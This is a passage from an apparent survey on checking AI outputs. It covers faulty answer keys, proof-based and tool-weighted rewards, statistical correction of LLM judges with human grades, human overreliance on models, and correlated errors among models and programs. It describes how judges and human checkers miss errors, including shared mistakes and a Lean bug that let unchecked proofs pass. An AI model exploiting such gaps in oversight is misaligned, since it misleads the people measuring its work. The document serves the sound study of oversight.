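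The software around the kernel can also fail. Before Lean version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success for a proof that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

### When the reference is wrong

An answer key can contain errors. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1, this gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The problem's author had swapped *x* and *u*, so even a faithful translation of the problem into Lean would produce a false theorem. Swapping them back gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, and both sides equal 16.

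Errors like this are common even in well-known datasets. Gupta and Joshi list wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval problems, annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query questions, and wrong labels on about 20% of PRM800K, a set of graded steps from mathematical solutions. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its expert-written benchmark of advanced mathematics, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

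A wrong key mostly causes false rejects. If 5% of the keys in the running example were wrong at random, even a perfect comparison would reject about 35 of the 700 correct answers. It would accept a wrong answer only if the policy had made the same mistake as the key. That would be unusual if the mistake were a typo, but much more likely if a similar model had written the key.

### Adding a proof to a vote

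*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to a majority-vote reward by requiring a proof of the winning answer. The policy writes eight solutions to a question, and the most frequent answer becomes the candidate. An automated pipeline then translates the question and the candidate into a Lean statement and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. Checking only one candidate per question reduces the computation needed.

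Failure to find a proof is weaker evidence, since the answer may be wrong, the translation may be faulty or the search may have stopped too soon. The team then falls back on ResZero, which slightly penalises the majority answer and scores each other answer by its share of the remaining votes. Suppose four solutions answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and the pipeline finds no proof of A. With the team's settings, each A gets a reward of −0.0025, each B gets +0.0858 and C gets −0.2475, which add up to zero across the eight solutions. ResZero therefore still relies on a vote among the remaining answers. If C is correct, training penalises it much more than the unproved majority answer.

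On the training questions, 84.5% of the answers the Lean pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. But the pipeline accepted only 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to the steps before the kernel, mainly translation.

The team trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives their average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

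| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, or majority vote if no proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof, or zero if no proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, or ResZero if no proof | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

For every model, the method with ResZero came within 0.4 points of training on the true answers. Proof without a fallback helped less, beating plain voting by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the Qwen models and doing slightly worse than voting on Llama.

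Chen and colleagues conclude from the low scores for "proof, or majority vote" that rewarding an unproved majority answer does harm. But as they define it, this reward goes to the majority answer with or without a proof, which makes it the same as a plain majority-vote reward. The two rows in their table should therefore match, yet they differ by as much as seven points. Results from training on majority votes may vary that much from one run to another. If so, the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence for any one method.

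### An imprecise check as a weight

An outside signal can help even if most of the answers it approves are wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turns each of the policy's solutions into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. In the best-performing setting, a solution counts as five votes if its answer matches the program's output. The answer with the most votes becomes the training label.

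Gupta and Joshi put the precision of this check at 25% to 39%, so most of the solutions it approved were wrong. The check can still be informative when correct solutions are rare. If a policy is right 8% of the time and 25% of its approved solutions are right, approval multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nearly four.

An answer with *n* solutions receives *n*(1 + 4*r*) votes, where *r* is the share of those solutions that pass the check. Suppose a wrong answer has 30 solutions and the correct one has 20. If 10% of the wrong solutions and 50% of the correct ones pass, the wrong answer gets 42 votes and the correct one gets 60. If both passed at the same rate, the wrong answer would win because it has more solutions.

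Discarding every solution that fails the check is riskier. The model might fail to turn any of the 20 correct solutions into working code, while one wrong solution passes by chance. A filter would then choose the wrong answer because of a single program. If that answer appeared only once, the weighted vote would still favour the correct one by 20 to 5. In the experiments, weights above one generally helped, whereas filtering was less reliable.

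The weighted vote outperformed ordinary majority-vote training on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gain was on the AIME competition questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. Part of that gain came from consulting another model, since the same verifier without an interpreter reached 18.3%.

The Python program follows the solution's reasoning, so it catches calculation errors better than misread questions. In the bike-trip problem, a solution that wrongly subtracts 20 from 60 can become a program that prints 40, and the interpreter then confirms the wrong answer. A tool that tests the solution against the question avoids this. For puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, the team had a language model translate the characters' statements into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 checked whether they could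 all hold. Training with this check raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while majority-vote training lowered it to 48.6%.

### When the tool is wrong

A tool can also return a plausible but false result. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 mathematics problems to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Both models scored 100% when the tools worked. When one tool result per problem was secretly replaced with a wrong value, Haiku fell to 72.4% and Sonnet to 81.5%.

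Requiring the model to review its work before finishing restored both scores to 100%. Offering a separate, optional check helped little, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. The models usually skipped it. They called a fresh copy of the model to review the result in 7 of 54 trials, and called a check that used a different mathematical method in 19 of 55.

The full recovery probably overstates the benefit of a review. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, so the model could check the tool's output independently. For example, when the tool returned 88/5 for the value of 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3, Sonnet worked out that the answer should be 16 and ran the tool again. The corruption also happened only once per problem. In 11 of the 55 graded trials with a required review, the model just repeated the call and received the true value, whereas a tool with a permanent fault would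 have returned the same error.

### Tests and statements written by a model

Writing tests and formal statements is slow, so developers often leave it to language models, which brings the models' errors back into the check. A policy that misreads a question can write a program and a test that share the misreading, and the wrong program will then pass. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair faulty ones were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Translation into formal statements can also let errors through, even when a sound kernel makes the final check: 15.5% of the answers that the *JURY-RL* pipeline accepted were wrong.

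Running the check still makes it harder for a wrong answer to pass. A judge may accept a bad solution because it sounds convincing, but a solution passes a test only if its output matches what the test requires. If a separate author writes the test without seeing the solution, a wrong answer passes only when the policy and the author make compatible mistakes. Suppose each misreads 10% of questions, and they misread a question the same way whenever both get it wrong. A shared mistake then passes on 1% of questions if their misreadings are independent, and on about 4.5% if they are as correlated as the errors of Kohli's nine judges. Using a separate author therefore helps less when the two are similar models, but it still catches more than half of the misreadings that would pass if the policy wrote its own tests.

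Experiments on separating the checker from the policy give mixed results. In the tool-verification work, letting the policy write its own checking programs raised Llama-3.2-3B's AIME score from 13.3% to 16.9%, and using a separate coding model instead raised it only slightly further, to 17.1%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the policy's own checks raised the score from 15.8% to 16.7%, while the separate model's checks raised it to 20.8%. The separate model solved only 1.7% of the AIME questions by itself, so the larger gain wasn't simply due to better mathematics. It may have helped because it was better at writing code.

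Koren tried separating author and critic on a problem in economic theory for which no proof assistant was available. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the arguments and OpenAI's Codex criticized them, with simulations to test numerical claims. This process exposed three false claims, but it was tried on only one problem, and nobody has independently verified the remaining results.

Developers can also check a test by running it on a solution known to be correct and one known to be wrong, which takes little time. A useful test must accept the first and reject the second. In Rajan's audit, an automated loop that ran candidate repairs before accepting them fixed 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks for $3.60.

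Formal statements are harder to check this way, because a provable statement can still differ from the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to compare 92 formal statements with the problems they were meant to express. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but about three in four of its warnings were false alarms. The team recommends using such models to select statements for review and having human experts make the final decision.

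## The case for human validation

People can measure how often a policy and its supervisor are wrong by grading a random sample of the policy's outputs. The sample can be small. If people grade 200 answers and find 60 wrong, the policy's true error rate is probably between 24% and 36%, whether it wrote ten thousand answers or ten million.

This calculation doesn't require errors to be independent. If the policy and the supervisor make the same mistake, the people grading the sample can still catch it, and the measured error rate will then include it. But the estimate is only as accurate as the grades, and in several experiments people often missed a model's errors.

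### Measuring errors without catching them

Suppose the policy in the running example writes 10,000 answers. The supervisor accepts 7,200 of them, and 900 of those are wrong. People and the supervisor then each grade another 200 answers from the same policy. On average, the people will find 60 wrong answers, 18 of which the supervisor accepted. These counts are enough to estimate the supervisor's false accept rate, but not to identify any of the 900 wrong answers it accepted earlier.

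A developer can still use the estimate to decide whether to correct a published score, replace the supervisor or stop a training run. Removing the 900 errors would take far more work, because someone would have to check the accepted answers one by one, or at least those the supervisor was least certain about.

Small samples also often miss rare errors. If one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including none. Finding no errors in 200 answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%.

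### Correcting the judge's score

The human grades can also correct the judge's score on the other 10,000 answers. One way is to estimate the judge's error rates from the sample and apply the earlier correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the separate error rates. It measures only how far the judge's average exceeds the people's:

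estimate = judge's average on the 10,000 − (judge's average on the 200 − people's average on the 200),

where an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. In the running example, the judge accepts 72% of the 10,000 answers. Of the 200 in the sample, it accepts on average 126 of the 140 correct answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, or 144 in total, while the people accept 140. The excess is 4 in 200, or 2 points, so the estimate is 70%. Any one sample will differ from these averages, but the estimate is right on average whatever the judge's error rates, provided that both sets of answers come from the same source.

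Its precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Let *s* be the judge's acceptance rate, *e* the share of answers on which it disagrees with the people, and *d* its average excess. If the judge alone grades *n* answers and both grade another *m*, then

variance = *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (*e* − *d*²)/*m*.

In the example, *s* is 0.72, *d* is 0.02, and *e* is 0.16 (9% false accepts plus 7% false rejects). The first term is about 0.00002 and the second about 0.0008, so the standard error is 2.9 points. With the 200 human grades alone, it would be 3.2 points.

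The 10,000 verdicts add so little because the correction comes from only 200 answers. The judge's excess of 4 is the difference between 18 false accepts and 14 false rejects, and both counts vary from sample to sample. Grading a million more answers with the judge would reduce the standard error only to 2.8 points. In this example, a judge that disagreed with people on more than about 21% of answers would make the estimate less precise than the human grades alone.

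A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight, *λ*:

estimate = people's average on the 200 + *λ* × (judge's average on the 10,000 − judge's average on the 200).

The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to the running example. A weight of 0 excludes the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best weight in the example is about 0.61.

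| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error | Human grades needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 72% | 0.4 points | – |
| 200 human grades alone | 70% | 3.2 points | 200 |
| Correction by estimated error rates | 70% | 4.2 points | 116 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 2.9 points | 257 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 70% | 2.6 points | 316 |

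The uncorrected score is misleading because it has the smallest standard error, yet its 95% interval, 71.1% to 72.9%, excludes the true value. More verdicts would only narrow the interval around 72%. Correcting by estimated error rates does worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human grades only to estimate those rates and discards the share of the 200 that people marked correct. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this correction in large samples.

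### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human grades. With unlimited verdicts and the best weight, a developer needs only 1 − *ρ*² times as many human grades for the same precision. If *q* is the policy's accuracy, then

*ρ*² = *q*(1 − *q*)J²/(*s*(1 − *s*)).

In the running example, *ρ*² is 0.375, so 125 human grades with the judge are as informative as 200 without it. Chen and colleagues show that when verdicts are either accept or reject, no method is more efficient in large samples than PPI++ with the best weight, unless the developer can make further assumptions about the judge.

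The formula limits how many human grades a judge can save when it is no more accurate than the policy. Suppose the policy is right more than half the time, and the judge does better than chance but is right no more often than the policy. The most informative judge of this kind errs only by rejecting correct answers, which makes 1 − *ρ*² equal to 1/(2*q*). If the judge and the policy are each right 90% of the time, the developer still needs at least 56 human grades for every 100 needed without the judge. Since *q* can't exceed 1, such a judge can't save more than half the grades. The limit matters most for the strongest models, because developers may have no better model to judge them.

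Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if *ρ*² is below 0.2. The judge in the running example falls just short of 0.4, even though it is right on 84% of answers.

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people on a sample, then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo found that this practice produces too many false discoveries. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a consistent judge has little random error to hide a small bias. Researchers therefore still need a correction even when agreement is high.

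### Too few grades, or grades from another model

With very few human grades, the corrections become unreliable. A sample of 20 answers from the running example would contain about six wrong ones, so the estimate of the false accept rate would have a standard error of about 19 points. The best weight for PPI++ must also be estimated from those 20 answers, and a poor estimate can make the result unstable. Arawjo's software adjusts the weight for this uncertainty and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human grades.

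*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* presents a method that accepts some bias in return for a more stable estimate. The method first uses the human grades to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the rates and the policy accuracy within those ranges that best fit all the data. For example, if the judge accepted two of six wrong answers, the method would restrict its false accept rate to between 19% and 57%. Each range has only a 75% probability of containing the true rate under the method's assumptions. In experiments, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Both gains were largest when human grades were scarce.

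Developers may also try to use fewer human labels by measuring a judge's error rates on one policy and reusing them for another. Suppose policy A is right 75% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Policy B is right only 70% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing. The judge still accepts 90% of B's correct answers but now accepts half of the wrong ones, so it accepts 78% of B's answers overall. Correcting that figure with the rates from A gives (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6, or 80%, which wrongly makes B appear more accurate than A.

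Fiedler found a reversal of this kind when comparing Qwen and Gemma on biology questions, where the shared correction gave a confidently negative difference although the true difference was positive. In simulations with low J, reusing error rates could make a comparison less accurate than using the judge's uncorrected scores. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

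### How well people check answers

All these corrections treat the human grades as ground truth. Suppose people in the running example accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 5% of correct ones. They would mark 72.5% of answers correct, and prediction-powered inference would change the judge's estimate from 72% to 72.5%, further from the true 70%. More grades from the same people would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

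*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge a model that is usually right. In the first study, 192 people each received four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they recorded an answer and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then gave a final answer. The team chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's answer was right on exactly three of the four.

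The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always copying the model. The average probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. They moved towards its wrong answers too, though less strongly than towards its right ones. When the model's answer was wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants finished with the correct one. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had itself produced arguments for the correct answer during the conversation. As checkers of the model's answers, the participants had a false accept rate of about 62% and a false reject rate of about 18%, which gives a J of only 0.2.

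In the second study, people had more time and better sources. The team recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, they recorded their own view, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4.

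Both groups did about as well as the model, with 73% accuracy for those given the list of suggested questions and 74% for the others. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't prevent this. The lists may have failed because the questions were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help. Ten other people, who never saw the model's answers, also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers.

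In an earlier, more encouraging experiment from 2022, people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise copied the model. That strategy improves accuracy without anyone having to detect a model's error, and it helps less as models learn more of what people know.

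### Checking an agent's work

People have more ways to check an answer when it is code, because they can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that failed the supplied tests in two, and faulty code that passed them in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

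Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found the fault spent nearly twice as long on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who missed it.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 attempts, so a lack of checking doesn't explain most of the failures. But in 23 attempts they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the program had to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, and the faulty version ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, but rerunning the example might not have. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault, but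 in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task immediately before had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as tentative.

People may be more effective when they can stop a project at fixed points. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran 280 AI-assisted social science projects using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main experiment, the model carried out one group of 100 projects without supervision. In a second group of 100, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the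 final paper. Three experts, who didn't know which setup had produced each project, found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised projects and 16% of the second group.

That comparison changed two things at once. The remaining 80 projects tested them separately, with 20 projects for each combination.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and results | 20% failed | 35% failed |
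| Model-written code for data and results | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Human approval was therefore associated with three fewer failures in 20 when fixed programs did the calculations and five fewer when the model did them. These are small differences for samples of this size. The scoring also favours human approval, because Zhu and colleagues count a paper that the person refused to publish as a success. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad papers out of circulation, but it doesn't measure how many sound papers that person would have rejected.

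One project shows how human approval can work. The model proposed to estimate the effect of a rural health insurance scheme by comparing rural and urban patients. A fixed statistical test showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. Early drafts understated the problem, and the person in charge eventually refused to approve the paper, relying on the test result, which the model's arguments couldn't change.

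### Improving human checks

It is safer to let people finish their research and submit a final grade before they see anything from the policy or the judge than to let them change their answers afterwards. In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered before seeing the model's output but could revise their answers later, and they still moved towards wrong answers. The ten participants who worked without the model's answers did about as well on average as those who saw them, and they couldn't have copied the model's mistakes. The group was small, but the result suggests that withholding the model's answer need not reduce accuracy much.

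Hiding the judge's verdicts also matters for the correction. If people in the running example saw each verdict first and adopted half of the wrong ones, only 9 of the 18 false accepts and 7 of the 14 false rejects would show up as disagreements. The measured excess would fall from 2 points to 1, and the corrected estimate would be 71%.

People can't grade some outputs, such as proofs and long programs, without reading them. In these cases, showing people arguments for both possible conclusions may help. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read such arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In programming, a more direct method is to have people write a test for each requirement before they look at the code.

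Planting known errors measures how well any of these procedures works. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) proposes pairing a verified case with a copy in which one fact is wrong. The altered copy tests whether the checker notices the error, and the verified case tests whether it raises false alarms. Lavinda tried this on ChatGPT with chemistry results. ChatGPT noticed three of five planted errors at first and found the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the verified case. This pilot had only six conversations and tested a model instead of people, but the same design works for human checkers. The hidden faults in the coding experiment were planted errors of this kind.

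The share of planted errors that checkers catch can also be used to estimate the total number of real errors. If checkers catch 40% of planted errors and find 20 real ones, the batch probably contains about 50 real errors. This assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the planted errors are more obvious, the checkers will look better than they are.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether people understand the AI-assisted research they approve. Independent auditors would select pieces of it and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, work that depends on it would stop until someone could. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to take more care when checking if they might be audited, citing a 1996 experiment in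 which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully. Nobody has yet shown that the audits reduce errors.

### When experts disagree

People may also give different grades because a question has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three reasons for disagreement. People may interpret the question differently, make careless mistakes, or find two answers acceptable but have to choose one. Taking the majority grade as ground truth treats all three kinds of disagreement as error.

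Requiring people to choose one label when either is defensible can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic, and either label is defensible for 40 of them. People label all 40 as not toxic. Judge A does the same but mislabels 10 of the clear cases. Judge B gets every clear case right but labels the 40 ambiguous comments as toxic. The usual comparison favors A, which agrees with people on 90% of the comments, over B, which agrees on 60%, even though all of B's labels are defensible.

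Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. The remedy is to keep the information that a forced choice discards, either by letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable or by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

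The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If two mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and they can go through the disputed step together. Discussion may never produce a single correct label when two people disagree about whether a joke is offensive. In that case, the developer can keep all the grades and choose a threshold, such as treating a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters say it is. Guerdan and colleagues describe that threshold as a policy decision. Moving it changes which outputs count as errors, which affects the corrected score.

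## How often checkers and systems make the same mistakes

The five proposed answers first differ on whether a second model provides an independent check. If models trained on similar text make the same mistakes, panels of checkers and flawed supervisors both become much less useful, and the case for outside evidence and human grading becomes stronger. Engineers debated much the same question about ordinary software in the 1980s.

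### Programs written from one specification

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Many analyses of the method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Under that assumption, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million.

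Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million new inputs. They counted a failure on an input if any of the program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

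Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. For example, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. They failed together 325 times, when chance alone would have produced about two such failures.

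The shared faults came from misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

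Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual development and thin testing. They pointed to their own experiment, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The strongest part of their reply is a replication by a NASA group that included one of the critics. The group analysed 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics preferred, and also rejected independence.

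The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a joint failure. One critic argued that a voting system fails only when most versions give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson also counted cases in which most versions failed in different ways, since the system then has no correct majority to follow. The distinction matters to a developer checking a model, because comparing two wrong answers reveals a problem only if they differ.

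*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screening. The table compares the two experiments, each of which used a million test inputs. The independent figures for a majority of three are calculated from the published results by assuming that programs fail independently.

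| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, majority of three programs | about 40 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting reduced failures in both experiments, but by far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. It cut failures by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs and only 3 for the agents', even though the agents' programs had fewer joint failures. When the agents' programs failed together, they failed in large groups. The published averages imply that an average of about 13 or more of the 48 programs failed on each of the 429 inputs where this happened. The benefit of voting also varied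 widely. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, but identifying them requires a reference program.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. An ambiguous passage makes a shared failure harder to interpret, because the programs may all implement a reasonable reading that differs from the reference program's. In their earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from the specification.

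### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. Its largest datasets came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

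A judge that solves each question itself and accepts any answer matching its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the policy. Suppose the judge also misses half of the questions the policy misses, and gives the same wrong answer as the policy on 60% of those. It then accepts 30% of the policy's wrong answers, the same rate as the supervisor in the running example. If the judge's and policy's mistakes overlapped only at random, it would accept 17%.

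Choosing a judge from another company removes only a small part of the overlap in errors. When two models both missed a question on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company than if they were equally accurate but came from different companies. Accuracy made a larger difference. Models from different companies agreed on about 60% of their joint errors when both had average accuracy, and on about 74% when both were one standard deviation above average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

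The team also used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because shared mistakes counted as correct. Some judges overrated models from their own company the most. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a correct answer was marked wrong wherever the judge's own answer was wrong.

### Measuring similarity beyond chance

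The percentages from Kim and colleagues cover only the questions that both models missed, so they don't show whether the models tend to miss the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of overlap in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

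Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the figure for two independent models of the same accuracy:

chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)*w*.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and *w* is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a CAPA of 1 means they always agree.

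Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, with the same wrong answer on six of those, they agree on 76 questions and CAPA is about 0.31. If they gave different wrong answers on all ten, CAPA would be about 0.13. An older measure based only on whether each model was right would have the same value in both cases.

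Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour similar models. Nine judges, given no answer key, marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions. They measured similarity and accuracy separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

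A judge should give higher scores to better models, and better models also tend to resemble a good judge, so the raw correlation between score and similarity proves little. The team therefore controlled for accuracy, in effect comparing equally accurate models. The correlation remained positive for all nine judges, between 0.35 and 0.65. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control, since some models may write better answers than their multiple-choice results suggest. The team also didn't show that similarity causes the higher scores. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do.

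Similarity also affects what a student can learn. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. The students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the team controlled for the difference in accuracy. While the theorem by Charikar and colleagues links the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor after training, Goel and colleagues' result suggests that a developer can partly predict the gain in advance.

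The students trained by the supervisor also learned things that a student trained on correct labels did not. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, they were right 42.2% of the time. A supervisor can therefore add knowledge as well as bring out existing abilities, provided its knowledge differs from the student's.

Models' mistakes may be becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

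### A model checking its own work

A checker has the most in common with the system it checks when both are the same model, and early attempts at self-correction went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their answers and then answer again. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier work that reported gains had used the answer key to decide when to stop, which kept models from replacing right answers with wrong ones. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The models Huang, Chen and colleagues tested had no special training in checking. A later proof system by Shao and colleagues, which was trained to check, made good use of its own reviews.

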